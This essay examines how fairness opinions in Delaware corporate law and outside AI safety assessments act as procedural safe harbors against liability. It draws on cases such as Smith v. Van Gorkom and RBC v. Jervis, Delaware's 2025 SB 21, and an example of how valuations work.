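# Fairness opinions and outside AI safety assessments as procedural safe harbors

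## What is a procedural safe harbor, and where do outside opinions come in?

A procedural safe harbor is a rule or practice that protects decision-makers from liability if they followed a set procedure, whatever the outcome. In American business, the procedure often includes buying an opinion from an outside expert. Directors who plan to sell their company pay an investment bank to judge the price, and companies that train powerful AI models invite outside organizations to test the models. Paying an outsider to examine a risky decision is a way of taking care if the people deciding want to know whether the decision is sound and might still change it, but not if they mainly want a document to show a judge afterwards.

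*Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), relays a warning from a group called The Future Society about "liability-washing", in which companies commission external audits to evade liability. Judges in company cases have faced the same problem for decades, and their approach starts with the duties that the law imposes on directors.

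### The duty of care and the business judgment rule

Most of the leading cases come from Delaware, which is widely regarded as the preeminent American forum for company law (Warren and Aronstam, 2007, *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule and Varying Standards of Judicial Review*). The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business and affairs under the direction of its board. Because directors manage other people's money, they owe the company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty (to put the company's interest before their own) and a duty of care. In Delaware, the duty of care requires directors to gather all the material information reasonably available to them before they decide, and to decide with due attention. The official standard for a breach is gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake, though Warren and Aronstam think that courts have often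 been stricter in practice.

When shareholders sue over a bad decision, courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith, and they do not review the merits of the decision. To rebut this presumption, the shareholder must present facts that show carelessness, disloyalty or bad faith. If the shareholder fails, the decision stands as long as some rational business purpose could explain it. If the shareholder succeeds, the directors must prove that the deal was entirely fair in both process and substance.

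The presumption is very strong. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* gives the example of American Express, whose directors passed up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money for no convincing reason. A New York court absolved them. Chancellor William Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) that a judge who thinks a decision "stupid" or even "egregious" still has no ground to hold the directors liable if they used a rational process or one adopted in good faith.

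A Delaware court applied this thinking in 2009 in a suit against Citigroup's directors. The bank had lost heavily on subprime mortgages, and shareholders said the directors had ignored years of warnings, including rising foreclosures and the bankruptcies of large lenders. According to the shareholders' own complaint, the board's risk committee had met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. To win on a theory of failed oversight, the shareholders needed specific facts pointing to bad faith, and warning signs in the market were not enough. The judge wrote that even catastrophic losses are not a basis for personal liability on their own.

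### Why judges review the process

It is easy to read such cases as judges looking after directors. The argument for the rule is better than that.

Judges are not business people, and Allen worried about "second guessing by ill-equipped judges or juries". Bratton and Sepe (2025), in *Substance and Process in Corporate Law*, go further and argue that nobody can reliably judge the merits of a corporate transaction. Market prices do not settle what a company is worth, so a court reviewing a price has to rely on experts. Each expert's choice of model is subjective and largely determines the answer, and even a sophisticated judge has no good way to challenge that choice. Lawyers do know how to investigate whether the directors met, asked questions and read the documents. Bratton and Sepe also model review of the merits and review of the process as games between an owner, a manager and a judge.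 When the judge reviews the merits, the manager has room to maneuver and moves the outcome toward what the manager wanted. The outcome stays closer to what is best for the owner when the judge reviews the process.

In hindsight, people also overestimate how predictable an outcome was. As the Citigroup judge pointed out, a huge loss may mean that the directors misjudged the risk, or that they judged it correctly and the unlikely thing happened, and one outcome is rarely enough to tell which.

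The last part of the case is that directors should be free to take worthwhile risks. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a one in five chance of returning $100 million, and otherwise returns nothing. On average it returns $20 million, so a shareholder invested in many companies wants every board to approve such projects. But four times in five the money is lost, and someone can find a memo that predicted the loss. A director who earns a fixed fee and might personally owe the $10 million would be foolish to agree. The Citigroup judge thought liability for wrong decisions would "cripple" directors' ability to earn returns by taking business risks. Allen thought that a test of liability that is hard to meet also makes qualified people more willing to serve on boards. He also asked on what moral basis shareholders could complain of an honest but poor judgment, when they had elected the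 directors and could have elected others.

A rule that punished every bad outcome would mostly punish people for bad luck. This and the earlier arguments make a strong case for procedural protection, and critics need to answer it.

The points about expertise and hindsight seem to apply fully to AI, since a jury is no better at judging a model's safety than at valuing a railcar business. The point about consent does not, because Citigroup's shareholders chose to own a bank, voted for its directors and stood to gain from its risks, while a stranger harmed by an AI system did none of these things. Bratton and Sepe accept that mandatory rules may be justified where a transaction hurts a third party by more than the two sides gain and bargaining cannot fix the problem. *Caremark* quotes an earlier judge, Learned Hand, who excused a weak director on the ground that directors "are not specialists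 like lawyers or doctors". That reason does not suit a company that trains the most capable AI models, because such a company is highly specialized.

### The two kinds of opinion

A fairness opinion is a letter, usually from a paid investment bank, stating that a deal's price is fair to a named party from a financial point of view. A bank might write to a company's directors that $55 a share in cash is fair to its shareholders. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved a sale at that price in 1980 without such a letter, and the Delaware Supreme Court held them liable in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. A fairness opinion makes a narrow claim, since a fair price may not be the best the board could have got. The bank also does not decide whether to sell.

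In an outside assessment, an organization separate from an AI company (the assessor) examines the company's models, safety claims or practices. Suppose a developer called Halden has trained a model with strong programming skills. Before release, Halden pays an assessor to spend three weeks trying to get the model to help break into computer networks. The assessor reports that Halden's safeguards blocked 94 of 100 attempts, describes the six that got through, and recommends a fix. An assessor may also report only what it tried and what happened, without a verdict like the bank's "fair", and leave Halden to decide whether 94 is enough.

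### Four strengths of legal effect

Halden releases the model without the fix. Six months later criminals use one of the six methods to shut down a hospital's network, and the hospital sues Halden for negligence. Under ordinary rules the hospital must prove that, more likely than not, Halden failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the damage. The law could give the completed assessment one of four main effects in this case.

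If the safe harbor grants **immunity**, Halden has to show only that the assessment met the conditions in the statute, such as an approved assessor, the required tests and a report on file. The judge then ends the case, even if the hospital has overwhelming proof that Halden was careless. The hospital can prevent this only by showing that the procedure was defective, for example because the assessor lacked approval.

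Delaware has come close to this for deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Since March 2025, such a deal has been safe from both injunctions and damages for breach of duty if it was properly approved by a committee with at least two disinterested directors or by a majority of the votes of disinterested shareholders. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals. The state's Supreme Court upheld the change in February 2026, in a case alleging that Clearway Energy overpaid its majority owner for an asset tied to an Idaho wind project (Bookout, Micheletti and Larkin, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*). The protection is not quite pure immunity, because the statute (reproduced by Counsel Stack) requires the committee to know the material facts and to act in good faith and without gross negligence, so a plaintiff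 can still dispute how attentive its members were. The statute does not mention fairness opinions. Approval by disinterested people protects the deal, and a bank's letter would matter mostly as evidence that the committee had informed itself.

An **affirmative defense** is a reason for the defendant to win even if the plaintiff proves everything in the complaint. The hospital first makes its ordinary case. Halden must then prove each element of the defense, and it loses if the evidence on any element is evenly balanced. If Halden need only prove that a qualified assessor did the work, the defense is nearly as good as immunity, and lawyers often plead immunities as affirmative defenses anyway. If Halden must also prove that it responded reasonably to the findings, the defense probably fails because of the missing fix.

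Under a **rebuttable presumption of care**, the judge starts by assuming that Halden was careful because it completed the assessment, and the hospital has to prove otherwise. The hospital would have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption alone changes little. It matters more when the law also requires stronger proof. Under the Delaware statute, for example, if a listed company's board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence tests, courts presume the director is disinterested in a deal to which the director is not a party, and a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. That requirement is hardest to meet at the start of a lawsuit, before the plaintiff has seen the defendant's internal documents, so the hospital would do well if it had the assessor's report and badly if the report were secret.

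If the report is merely admissible evidence, the jury considers it along with everything else. The hospital keeps its ordinary burden of proof and Halden has to prove nothing, though Halden will want to argue that a careless company would not have hired an assessor. The hospital's lawyer will read the jury the page about the six successful attempts. NTIA expected information from audits and similar checks to help injured people bring claims and to help companies show that their processes were defensible.

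The report's content matters most at this weakest level and least under immunity, where a thorough assessment and a feeble one protect Halden equally if both meet the statute's conditions. Some statutes and bills give AI assessments legal weight, and legislators who do this are therefore also deciding how much the assessor's findings will matter in court. Few commenters to NTIA discussed safe harbors. Some of those who did doubted that AI companies should have one for the harms their systems cause, and a number wanted protection for researchers who test the systems.

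### Four jobs for one document

An outside opinion can do more than provide protection in court. It can inform the decision-maker. Halden's managers, for example, may not have known about the six methods until the assessor found them. It can also restrain the decision-maker if a bad result has consequences that the company cannot ignore. If a board has made a bank's letter a condition of a sale, the sale cannot go ahead when the bank refuses to sign. Halden had not promised anyone that it would wait for a clean report, so its assessor could inform it but not restrain it.

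An opinion can also inform outsiders, such as shareholders about to vote or customers deciding whether to trust a model. They need to see the text and know who paid for it. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, partly addresses this in its rule *5150. Fairness Opinions*. If a bank has reason to know that public shareholders will see its letter or a description of it, the letter must disclose whether the bank's pay depends on the deal going through.

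One document can serve several of these purposes at once, so the answer to "care or cover?" is often both. Halden's chief engineer may have wanted the test results, while its general counsel wanted a record of the assessment. The purposes can also conflict. If the report only counts as evidence, a specific warning helps the engineers but adds legal risk, so the lawyers have reason to hope for a vaguer one. If the report brings immunity, the assessor can write frankly without worrying the lawyers, but Halden has less to fear from leaving the six methods unfixed.

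## How did the fairness opinion become a defense for directors, and when does it fail?

Delaware law does not require boards to get fairness opinions before selling a company. Boards began buying them routinely after 1985, when the state's Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving a sale without finding out what the company was worth.

### The sale of Trans Union

In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, Trans Union's chairman and chief executive, was nearing 65 and mandatory retirement. The company's leasing business produced plenty of cash but too little taxable income to use its tax credits, and one solution was to sell to a company with large taxable profits. Horsey's majority opinion in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) traces the price of $55 a share to a financing calculation. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, had made rough calculations for a leveraged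 buyout, in which the buyer borrows most of the price and repays the loans from the company's cash flow. They suggested that a buyer could easily finance $50 a share but would struggle at $60. Van Gorkom chose $55, or $690 million for the whole company, and had the controller check whether a buyer could repay the debt within five years. The controller found that $50 million to $80 million would remain. Nobody had tried to work out what Trans Union was worth when Van Gorkom took the figures to the home of Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, and suggested the price himself.

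Pritzker agreed within days and demanded an answer by the evening of Sunday, September 21. The board met the day before. Van Gorkom did not invite the company's investment bank, Salomon Brothers. Most of his senior managers had opposed the deal at a meeting an hour earlier, and Romans had called the price too low. Van Gorkom gave the directors a twenty-minute talk without documents, and did not mention that the $55 was his own idea or how he had reached it. Romans told them the price was "in the range of a fair price" but at the low end of that range, and that his study was not a valuation.

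None of the directors asked to see the study. They also didn't ask why $55 was at the bottom of the range, or whether the finance department could value the company in the 36 hours before Pritzker's deadline. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the merger agreement that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

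The directors had respectable arguments, and the trial judge accepted them. Pritzker was paying $17 a share more than the market price of about $38. Four of the five outside directors ran companies, and the fifth had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school. The shareholders would not vote until February, so anyone who thought the company was worth more had months to bid.

The Supreme Court rejected all of this. The directors believed that the market undervalued the shares, so a premium over the market price was weak evidence of their value. The directors' experience could not make up for information they had never asked for. As for rival bids, the original agreement barred Trans Union from seeking any. An October amendment lifted the ban but let the board withdraw only for a better deal that was already complete or fully signed. The buyout firm Kohlberg, Kravis, Roberts (KKR)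 offered $60 a share in December, subject to financing, and withdrew within hours after a key Trans Union manager left its bidding group. General Electric's credit arm was ready to offer $2 to $5 more than Pritzker but needed another 60 to 90 days, and Pritzker refused the delay.

The court found the directors grossly negligent in how they reached their decision and ordered judgment against them for the fair value of the shares. Nobody had accused them of fraud or self-dealing, and the shareholders had not claimed that $55 was grossly inadequate.

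### Why boards buy a letter that the law does not require

Horsey wrote that the majority did not mean to imply that "an outside valuation study is essential", and that insiders are often better placed than outsiders to gather the relevant information. By that reasoning, the directors might have been protected if they had asked Romans to do a proper valuation and then questioned him about it. Several directors testified that a lawyer at the meeting had told them they did not need a fairness opinion. Horsey wrote that, if so, the lawyer was right about the law, but the advice was "meaningless" to a board that had no other adequate information about value.

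Boards drew a more cautious lesson, largely because of the sums involved. At $55 a share, $690 million buys about 12.5 million shares. If a court had put the fair value at KKR's $60, the shortfall would have been roughly $63 million, and the directors would have owed it personally. By comparison, a bank charged $500,000 for a fairness opinion in the 2011 sale of the ambulance company Rural/Metro, the subject of Valihura's judgment in *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (2015). Since the company pays the fee and the opinion protects the directors, few directors would turn one down, even if they expected to learn nothing from it.

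Managers' own interests can also bias an inside valuation. In the autumn of 1980, Romans and some of his colleagues helped KKR prepare its offer, under which members of senior management would have been among the buyers. Managers who may buy the company have a reason to prefer a low valuation, and those who expect a new owner to keep them on have a reason to want the sale approved. An outside bank looks more neutral, although the way banks earn their fees can bias them too.

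According to the State of Delaware's corporate law website, courts generally consider how much time directors had, what they reviewed and how critically, and whether they sought expert financial or legal advice. Directors who hire a bank have sought expert financial advice. The bank's slides also give them something to review, but how critically they read the slides is still up to them.

### What a director must show to rely on an expert

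Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law had protected directors who rely on experts for decades before the Trans Union sale. A director is "fully protected in relying in good faith" on an outsider's opinion or report if the director reasonably believes the subject is within the outsider's "professional or expert competence" and the outsider was selected "with reasonable care" on the company's behalf (Uebler, *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, 2010). The section is not limited to bankers. Uebler mentions lawyers, economists and professors, and an assessor of AI models could presumably qualify too.

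Good faith requires honesty, so a director who suspects the figures are wrong but votes yes because a bank approved them is not relying in good faith. Trans Union's directors were honest but still lost on this point. They said they had relied on Van Gorkom and Romans, whose reports could count because the section also covers reports by a company's own officers. Horsey answered that a report must be relevant to the decision and must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom was describing an agreement he had not read, and Romans had studied whether a buyer could finance the purchase, not what the company was worth. The rush and the missing documents should have prompted the directors to ask questions, and a few would have exposed both problems.

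The competence condition applies separately to each subject. A director could reasonably treat a bank that regularly values companies as an expert on the price of a merger, but not on whether the merger breaks competition law. Because the protection depends on what the director reasonably believed, a director can keep it even if an expert with excellent credentials turns out to be incompetent.

A committee or a manager can select the expert "by or on behalf of the corporation," so the whole board need not interview banks. Careful selection means checking the expert's record and interests. A board that hires the first bank its chief executive suggests, without asking what other business the bank does with the buyer, will find this condition harder to meet than a board that interviewed three banks.

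Meeting all these conditions helps directors only against a claim of carelessness. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, has confined the defense to duty-of-care cases, so directors with a personal interest in a deal cannot use it. Uebler objects that the statute contains no such limit. He argues that the limit makes interested directors who act honestly guarantee the quality of their experts' advice, and he would protect them where the unfair part of a deal came from that advice. He grants that the court is right to worry about protecting people who profited from an unfair transaction, but the worry is stronger than he allows. An interested director can often influence which expert the company hires and what figures the expert sees, and a court may find it very hard to tell afterwards whether the unfairness began with the expert.

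*Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) set out how a shareholder can defeat the defense. The board of the Walt Disney Company had approved an employment contract for Michael Ovitz, its new president, who left after about fourteen months with severance that the shareholders put at more than $140 million. A pay expert had advised the board on the contract, and he later said he wished he had calculated what it would cost to fire Ovitz. The Delaware Supreme Court gave examples of what shareholders could allege, with specific facts, to get past a board's reliance on an expert:

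1. The directors did not in fact rely on the expert.
2. They did not rely in good faith.
3. They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence.
4. Nobody took reasonable care in selecting the expert, and the directors were to blame for that.
5. The directors failed to consider something important and available that was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said or left out.
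6. The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

Most of the list follows the wording of the statute. The fifth item goes further by holding directors responsible for a glaring gap in the expert's work. The shareholders argued that the missing calculation was such a gap. The court found that their complaint did not show this but allowed them to file a new one, and Disney's directors eventually won at trial. If failing to add up the cost of a severance package does not clearly defeat the directors' defense, a plaintiff who attacks a bank's choice of growth rate has little chance of succeeding on this ground.

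### What the letter is for once damages are gone

In 1986 Delaware's legislature added Section 102(b)(7) to the Delaware Code's *Title 8 Corporations*. It lets a company put a clause in its charter that removes directors' personal liability to the company and its shareholders for money damages. The clause cannot protect directors who were disloyal, acted in bad faith, knowingly broke the law or took an improper personal benefit, but it can protect directors who were careless, even grossly so. Trans Union's directors would probably have owed nothing under such a clause, since nobody had accused them of anything worse than carelessness. Companies can now extend the clause to officers, except in suits brought by the company or on its behalf.

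Directors still have reason to buy a fairness opinion even when the clause protects them from paying damages for carelessness, because a judge can still block a sale before it closes. Under a line of cases that began with *Revlon* in 1986, Delaware courts also look more closely when directors sell control of a company. They ask whether the board acted reasonably to get the best price available, and a board with no valuation will have trouble showing that it did. A board can lose even with an opinion. Valihura cites a case in which the Court of Chancery halted a sale by the banking company BankAtlantic although two banks had each supplied a fairness opinion.

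The shareholders' vote also matters, because Valihura notes that a court will rarely fault a board that acted in good faith, left room for other bidders and gave fully informed shareholders a free vote. Companies usually summarize the bank's analysis in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote, so the opinion helps to show that shareholders were informed. The exceptions in section 102(b)(7) give boards another reason to get an opinion. A shareholder who wants damages now has to argue that the directors acted in bad faith, which is harder if the board hired a bank and listened to it.

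Directors also care what judges say about them, and a court can find that they breached their duty even when they owe no money. Skadden (2014) warned that a footnote in the trial court's Rural/Metro decision left a gap in the "full" protection that section 141(e) seems to promise conscientious directors.

### The stricter test for pension trustees

People who manage American workplace pensions face a tougher rule. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires them to act with the care and skill of a prudent person familiar with such matters. They are liable for ordinary carelessness, and the law voids agreements that would excuse them. Many cases involve employee stock ownership plans, which hold shares in the employer and often buy them from the company's owner. Trustees who approve a purchase from an insider must prove that the plan paid no more than fair market value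 and that they determined that value in good faith.

In *Donovan v. Cunningham* (1983), the trustees of an employee stock ownership plan had bought shares from the company's owner, relying on an appraisal that was more than a year old. The business had not developed as the appraiser had assumed, and the trustees had not checked. A federal appeals court held that an appraisal is a tool, useful only if used properly, and not a "magic wand" for trustees to wave over a transaction. Justice Horsey cited the case in *Van Gorkom*, where he wrote that directors must assess information "with a critical eye".

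A second appeals court turned this into three steps in *Howard v. Shay* (1996), a case about the price at which an employee plan sold its shares. Trustees who want to rely on an expert must investigate the expert's qualifications, give the expert complete and accurate information, and make certain that relying on the advice is reasonably justified in the circumstances. Hiring an expert is evidence of a thorough investigation but not a complete defense.

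The text of section 141(e) contains no equivalent of the second step. Suppose a bank values a company using management's sales forecast, and the forecast leaves out the recent loss of a large customer. A Delaware director who did not know about the loss can probably still rely on the bank, but a pension trustee has to show that the bank received the right figures. The third step requires the trustee to understand the report well enough to notice when its assumptions no longer hold.

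The stricter test makes sense for employees whose retirement savings are mostly in their employer's shares, even though it makes the trustee's job slower, more expensive and more frightening. The case for letting directors take risks assumes that shareholders have invested in many companies. These employees cannot spread the risk, and may lose their jobs and pensions together.

### How a bank's conflict undid the protection

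Rural/Metro ran ambulances and private fire services in 22 states. In December 2010 a special committee of its board hired RBC Capital Markets as its main financial adviser and a second bank, Moelis, in a supporting role. EMS, the parent of Rural's largest competitor, was also for sale, and RBC wanted to lend money to whoever bought it. RBC's bankers believed that running Rural's sale would help them get that work. According to Valihura, RBC hoped to earn up to $60.1 million from the two deals, including as much as $55 million for financing. RBC told the committee that it might offer loans to buyers of Rural, and the committee's lawyer warned that it would have to be especially vigilant if it chose RBC. But RBC did not tell the committee that it planned to use Rural's sale to win business from the bidders for EMS.

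Because of the plan, RBC timed the auction to match the sale of EMS, which kept many of the larger private equity firms busy. Confidentiality rules also made it hard for one firm to pursue both companies. The firm that won EMS said it might pay more for Rural than others could, and asked for a deadline in April. The board followed its advisers' recommendation not to wait. Warburg Pincus, which had dropped out of the race for EMS, was the only bidder with its financing in place. It offered $17 a share and then $17.25. While RBC was negotiating that price for Rural, its senior bankers were pressing Warburg to borrow from RBC, offering a $65 million credit line to another company Warburg owned as an inducement.

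RBC prepared its fairness opinion on Saturday, March 26, 2011. That morning's draft compared Rural with companies sold in earlier takeovers and used management's figures to value it at no less than $15.49 a share. By the afternoon, that minimum was $11.54. A second range, which RBC said reflected the consensus of Wall Street analysts, fell from $13.31–$19.15 to $8.19–$16.71, so Warburg's offer of $17.25 was now above the entire range. RBC also used discounted cash flow, a method that values a company by its expected future cash and gives less weight to later years. The lead banker wrote to colleagues about the result, "I thought we were going to try to reduce dcf?" The discounted cash flow range then came down slightly, to $16.28–$21.07. One of the two supposedly independent reviewers approved the revised document without reading it because he could not log in to the bank's network.

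The full board received no valuations until 9:42 p.m. on Sunday. It met at 11 p.m. and approved the sale after midnight.

Unlike Trans Union's board, Rural's had a special committee, an auction, two banks and written valuations. The Delaware Supreme Court still agreed with the trial judge that the directors had breached their duty. Valihura wrote that section 141(e) protects directors, but that they must be "active and reasonably informed" when they oversee a sale, which includes identifying and responding to conflicts of interest. They need not constantly investigate their own adviser, but they should require it to disclose conflicts throughout the process, because it may be the only one that knows about them. Moelis's advice did not make up for the directors' failures, because they had treated it as secondary and most of Moelis's fee also depended on a sale.

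RBC paid most of the damages. Before the trial the directors had agreed to settle for $6.6 million and Moelis for $5 million, so RBC defended the case alone. The trial judge valued Rural at $21.42 a share, $4.17 more than the shareholders had received, which made total damages of about $91.3 million. He held RBC responsible for 83 percent, or about $75.8 million plus interest, because it had knowingly helped the directors breach their duty. He assigned the rest to two directors who had their own reasons to favor a quick sale: the chairman, whose hedge fund owned a large stake, and the chief executive.

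RBC argued that all the directors should bear equal shares of the damages. The court refused, partly because Rural's charter contained a section 102(b)(7) clause, so directors who had only been careless would have owed no damages. Shearman (2015) pointed out that a clause protecting directors can therefore increase what an unprotected adviser has to pay. The case was also the first in which Delaware's highest court held a financial adviser liable for aiding a board's breach of the duty of care.

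The ruling against RBC gives banks a strong reason not to deceive their clients but a weaker one to do careful work, since an honest but careless bank is probably safe from this kind of claim. The shareholders won because they could prove, largely from RBC's own emails, that the bank had misled the board on purpose. The Supreme Court called its holding narrow and declined to adopt the trial judge's description of financial advisers as "gatekeepers", reasoning that a bank's duties depend mainly on its contract.

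The damages are less certain than their precision suggests. To reach $21.42, the trial judge had to choose a long-term growth rate of 3.7 percent and take the midpoint between two measures of investment risk, the kind of exercise Bratton and Sepe distrust. RBC argued that the auction was better evidence of value, since no other bidder had come forward after the deal was announced, but RBC had kept some of the likeliest bidders away, which weakens that argument. Rural went bankrupt in 2013, and the trial judge refused to consider a statement from its new finance chief about what had gone wrong. The bankruptcy is weak evidence of what the company was worth in March 2011, because it came two years after the sale and under a different owner.

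### Delaware's safe harbors of 2025

Section 141(e) and charter clauses mainly help directors who were careless. SB 21, a Delaware law passed in March 2025, addresses conflicts of interest by protecting properly approved deals with controlling shareholders. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) explains that the law also covers transactions in which directors or officers have a personal interest. Legislators were responding to court decisions, including one about the dating company Match Group, that had subjected more deals with controlling shareholders to full review for fairness (Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026)).

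The change makes the quality of a fairness opinion matter less. In a full fairness review, the other side's experts attack the bank's valuation directly. Under the safe harbor, the judge does not review the price if the deal was properly approved, so a mediocre valuation can be enough as long as the committee that approved the deal was not grossly negligent in relying on it. Judges will have to decide how closely the committee's members needed to read what the bank gave them. The court faced the same issue in *Van Gorkom*, but a committee that passes the test now also protects the controlling shareholder on the other side of the deal.

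Thomas Rutledge, the shareholder who had sued over Clearway Energy's $117 million purchase from its majority owner, challenged SB 21. He argued that legislators had taken away powers that belong to the Court of Chancery and had wiped out existing claims. He could make the second argument because SB 21 also applies to past transactions, unless a lawsuit over them was already pending or finished by February 17, 2025 (Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*). The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments.

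Clearway's lawyers had told the court that the law does not extinguish claims against directors and only "prescribes the framework for adjudicating them". The ruling did not decide whether Clearway's purchase qualifies for protection. The company's general counsel said afterwards that it would defend itself against the underlying claims in the Court of Chancery (Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State's Business Law* (2026)).

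## How is a fairness opinion made, and why is it called a rubber stamp?

A fairness opinion is usually two or three pages long, and only one sentence, near the end, is about whether the price is fair. Bankers reach that judgment by turning a forecast of the company's future into a range of values and checking whether the offer falls inside it. They have a lot of discretion in doing this, and the managers who want the deal often choose the bank. Bebchuk and Kahan noted in *Fairness Opinions* (1989) that many people already thought these letters often just rubber-stamped managers' decisions.

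### From the engagement to the letter

Suppose the board of Calder, a trucking company with no debt, is considering a $1.2 billion offer. The board asks the bank already helping with the sale for a fairness opinion. According to *Fairness Opinions* (Davidoff, 2006), a company in this position usually agrees not to hold the bank liable for anything short of gross negligence or willful misconduct.

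The bankers start with forecasts of Calder's revenues and costs, which usually come from Calder's own managers, even if those managers want the sale to go through.

Next the bankers value Calder in several ways. If investors pay 11 to 15 times next year's cash flow for shares in similar publicly traded trucking companies, and Calder expects $100 million, this method values it at $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion. If buyers in past deals paid 20 to 40 percent more than the market price for similar companies, and Calder's shares trade at a total of $950 million, a second method gives $1.14 billion to $1.33 billion. Both ranges depend on which companies the bankers consider similar. A third method, discounted cash flow, adds up the cash that Calder should produce in the future. Bankers may also value each division separately, or estimate what the trucks and depots would sell for if the company closed.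 Davidoff found no industry standard for how much weight to give each method.

In many banks an internal committee then reviews the work. Bebchuk and Kahan expect such committees to stop indefensible opinions, because those would embarrass the bank or get it sued. They do not expect a committee to resist the bank's interest in pleasing clients, since the committee's members work for the bank. Shearson Lehman Hutton, then a large bank, told them that a committee monitored all its fairness opinions but that the bank had no written guidelines or fixed standards for issuing them.

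The bankers usually give their opinion aloud at the meeting where the board votes, and confirm it in the letter. They also give the directors a "board book" with the calculations. Davidoff thinks any value the opinion has lies in those calculations. Leo Strine, then a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, took the same view in a case about the company Pure Resources. He described the letter's conclusion as wrapped in "a gauze of protective language" and ordered the company to give shareholders a fair summary of the bank's analysis.

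Most of the letter is language that protects the bank. When AT&T agreed to merge with SBC in 2005, its bank wrote that it had relied on the information it received as complete and accurate, without independently verifying it, and that it was not recommending how shareholders should vote. Banks address the letter to the board, even though they are judging the price offered to shareholders, to make it harder for shareholders to sue for having relied on it.

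The bank also does not claim that the price is the best available. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained in the Federal Register (2007) that an opinion concerns whether a price is within a fair range. Maytag's board received a fairness opinion on a sale at $14 a share, and the company later agreed to sell at $21. Guidant's board received one at about $64, and a rival bidder then agreed to pay $80. Davidoff points out that such cases do not prove the first opinion wrong, because a valuation does not predict what the highest bidder will pay. They do show that a board learns little from a fairness opinion about whether it should keep looking for a better offer.

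### How one forecast can support many prices

A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because an investor could earn a return on today's dollar and because next year's might never be paid. The discount rate measures how much less. At 10 percent, $110 next year is worth $100 now, and so is $121 in two years.

Suppose Calder produces C dollars of cash next year, the amount then grows at a rate g every year, and the discount rate is r. Its value is

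C/(1+r) + C(1+g)/(1+r)² + C(1+g)²/(1+r)³ + …

Each term equals the previous one multiplied by (1+g)/(1+r). If r is larger than g, the terms shrink, and the whole series adds up to

Value = C / (r − g)

With $100 million of cash next year, a discount rate of 11 percent and growth of 2 percent, Calder is worth $100 million divided by 0.09, or about $1.11 billion. If the discount rate is just two points lower, at 9 percent, and growth is just one point higher, at 3 percent, the divisor falls to 0.06 and the value rises by half, to about $1.67 billion.

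| Discount rate | 2% growth | 2.5% growth | 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $1.43 billion | $1.54 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 10% | $1.25 billion | $1.33 billion | $1.43 billion |
| 11% | $1.11 billion | $1.18 billion | $1.25 billion |

The $1.2 billion offer is lower than seven of these nine values but still inside the range, so the bank can call it fair. The bank could also call an offer of $1.4 billion or $1.6 billion fair.

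A banker can defend any of these inputs. Davidoff reports that long-term growth rates are typically 2 to 3 percent, and that banks usually set the discount rate with the capital asset pricing model. For a company without debt, the model takes the interest rate on safe government bonds and adds the extra return investors expect from shares in general, multiplied by beta, a measure of how strongly the company's shares move with the market. If bonds pay 4 percent and Calder's beta is 1, a banker who expects an extra return of 7 percent gets a discount rate of 11 percent, and one who expects 5 percent gets 9 percent.

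Academics and bankers disagreed about this number. Davidoff wrote that bankers had historically used 7 to 9 percent, while newer research supported 5 or 6, and that banks had only partly adopted the lower figures. They had little reason to hurry, since companies were buying the opinions anyway. At 2 percent growth, lowering the number from 7 to 5 percent raises Calder's value from $1.11 billion to $1.43 billion. An outdated figure can therefore make a low offer look fair even if nobody is trying to help the buyer.

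In practice, bankers forecast each of the first three to ten years separately and use the formula only for later years. This helps only somewhat, because at a 10 percent discount rate and 2.5 percent growth, about 70 percent of Calder's value comes from cash it will produce after the fifth year, when nobody can predict much about the trucking business.

The forecast matters just as much. If Calder's managers cut next year's expected cash flow from $100 million to $90 million, the whole range falls by a tenth, to between $1.0 billion and $1.5 billion. An offer of $1.05 billion, which was below every value in the table, is now within the range and counts as fair. The bank would not have to change its letter, because it never promised to check the forecast.

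Valuations in real disputes can differ even more. In *Andaloro v. PFPC Worldwide*, a 2005 Delaware case, minority shareholders challenged the price the bank PNC had paid for their shares in a subsidiary. Both sides' experts used discounted cash flow and largely agreed on management's forecasts, but the company's expert valued the shares at $21.35 each and the shareholders' expert at more than $60. Strine, again the judge, went through their choices one at a time and arrived at $32.08.

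Even a careful critic can have trouble showing that a valuation is wrong. Davidoff criticizes several of the judge's steps, including the assumption that the subsidiary would grow by 5 percent a year forever. He argues that at that rate it would eventually outgrow the American economy, which had grown by an average of 3.4 percent a year. But the 3.4 percent excludes inflation, and Davidoff admits that the judge's figure may have included it, in which case 5 percent is not obviously too high.

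The experts in *Andaloro* worked for opposite sides in a lawsuit, so their figures probably exaggerate how far apart neutral bankers would be. Davidoff also believes that a rigorous and unbiased valuation gives a board useful information. He wanted a quasi-public body to set standards for the calculations and require fuller disclosure of them.

Under Bebchuk and Kahan's simpler proposal, courts would give more weight to an opinion if the bank tells directors the range it found and how that range changes under different assumptions. Calder's directors would then see that $1.2 billion is near the bottom of the range. To make the offer look generous, a bank would have to defend a range starting well below $1.1 billion, which is harder than defending a statement that the offer is fair.

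### Fair compared with what?

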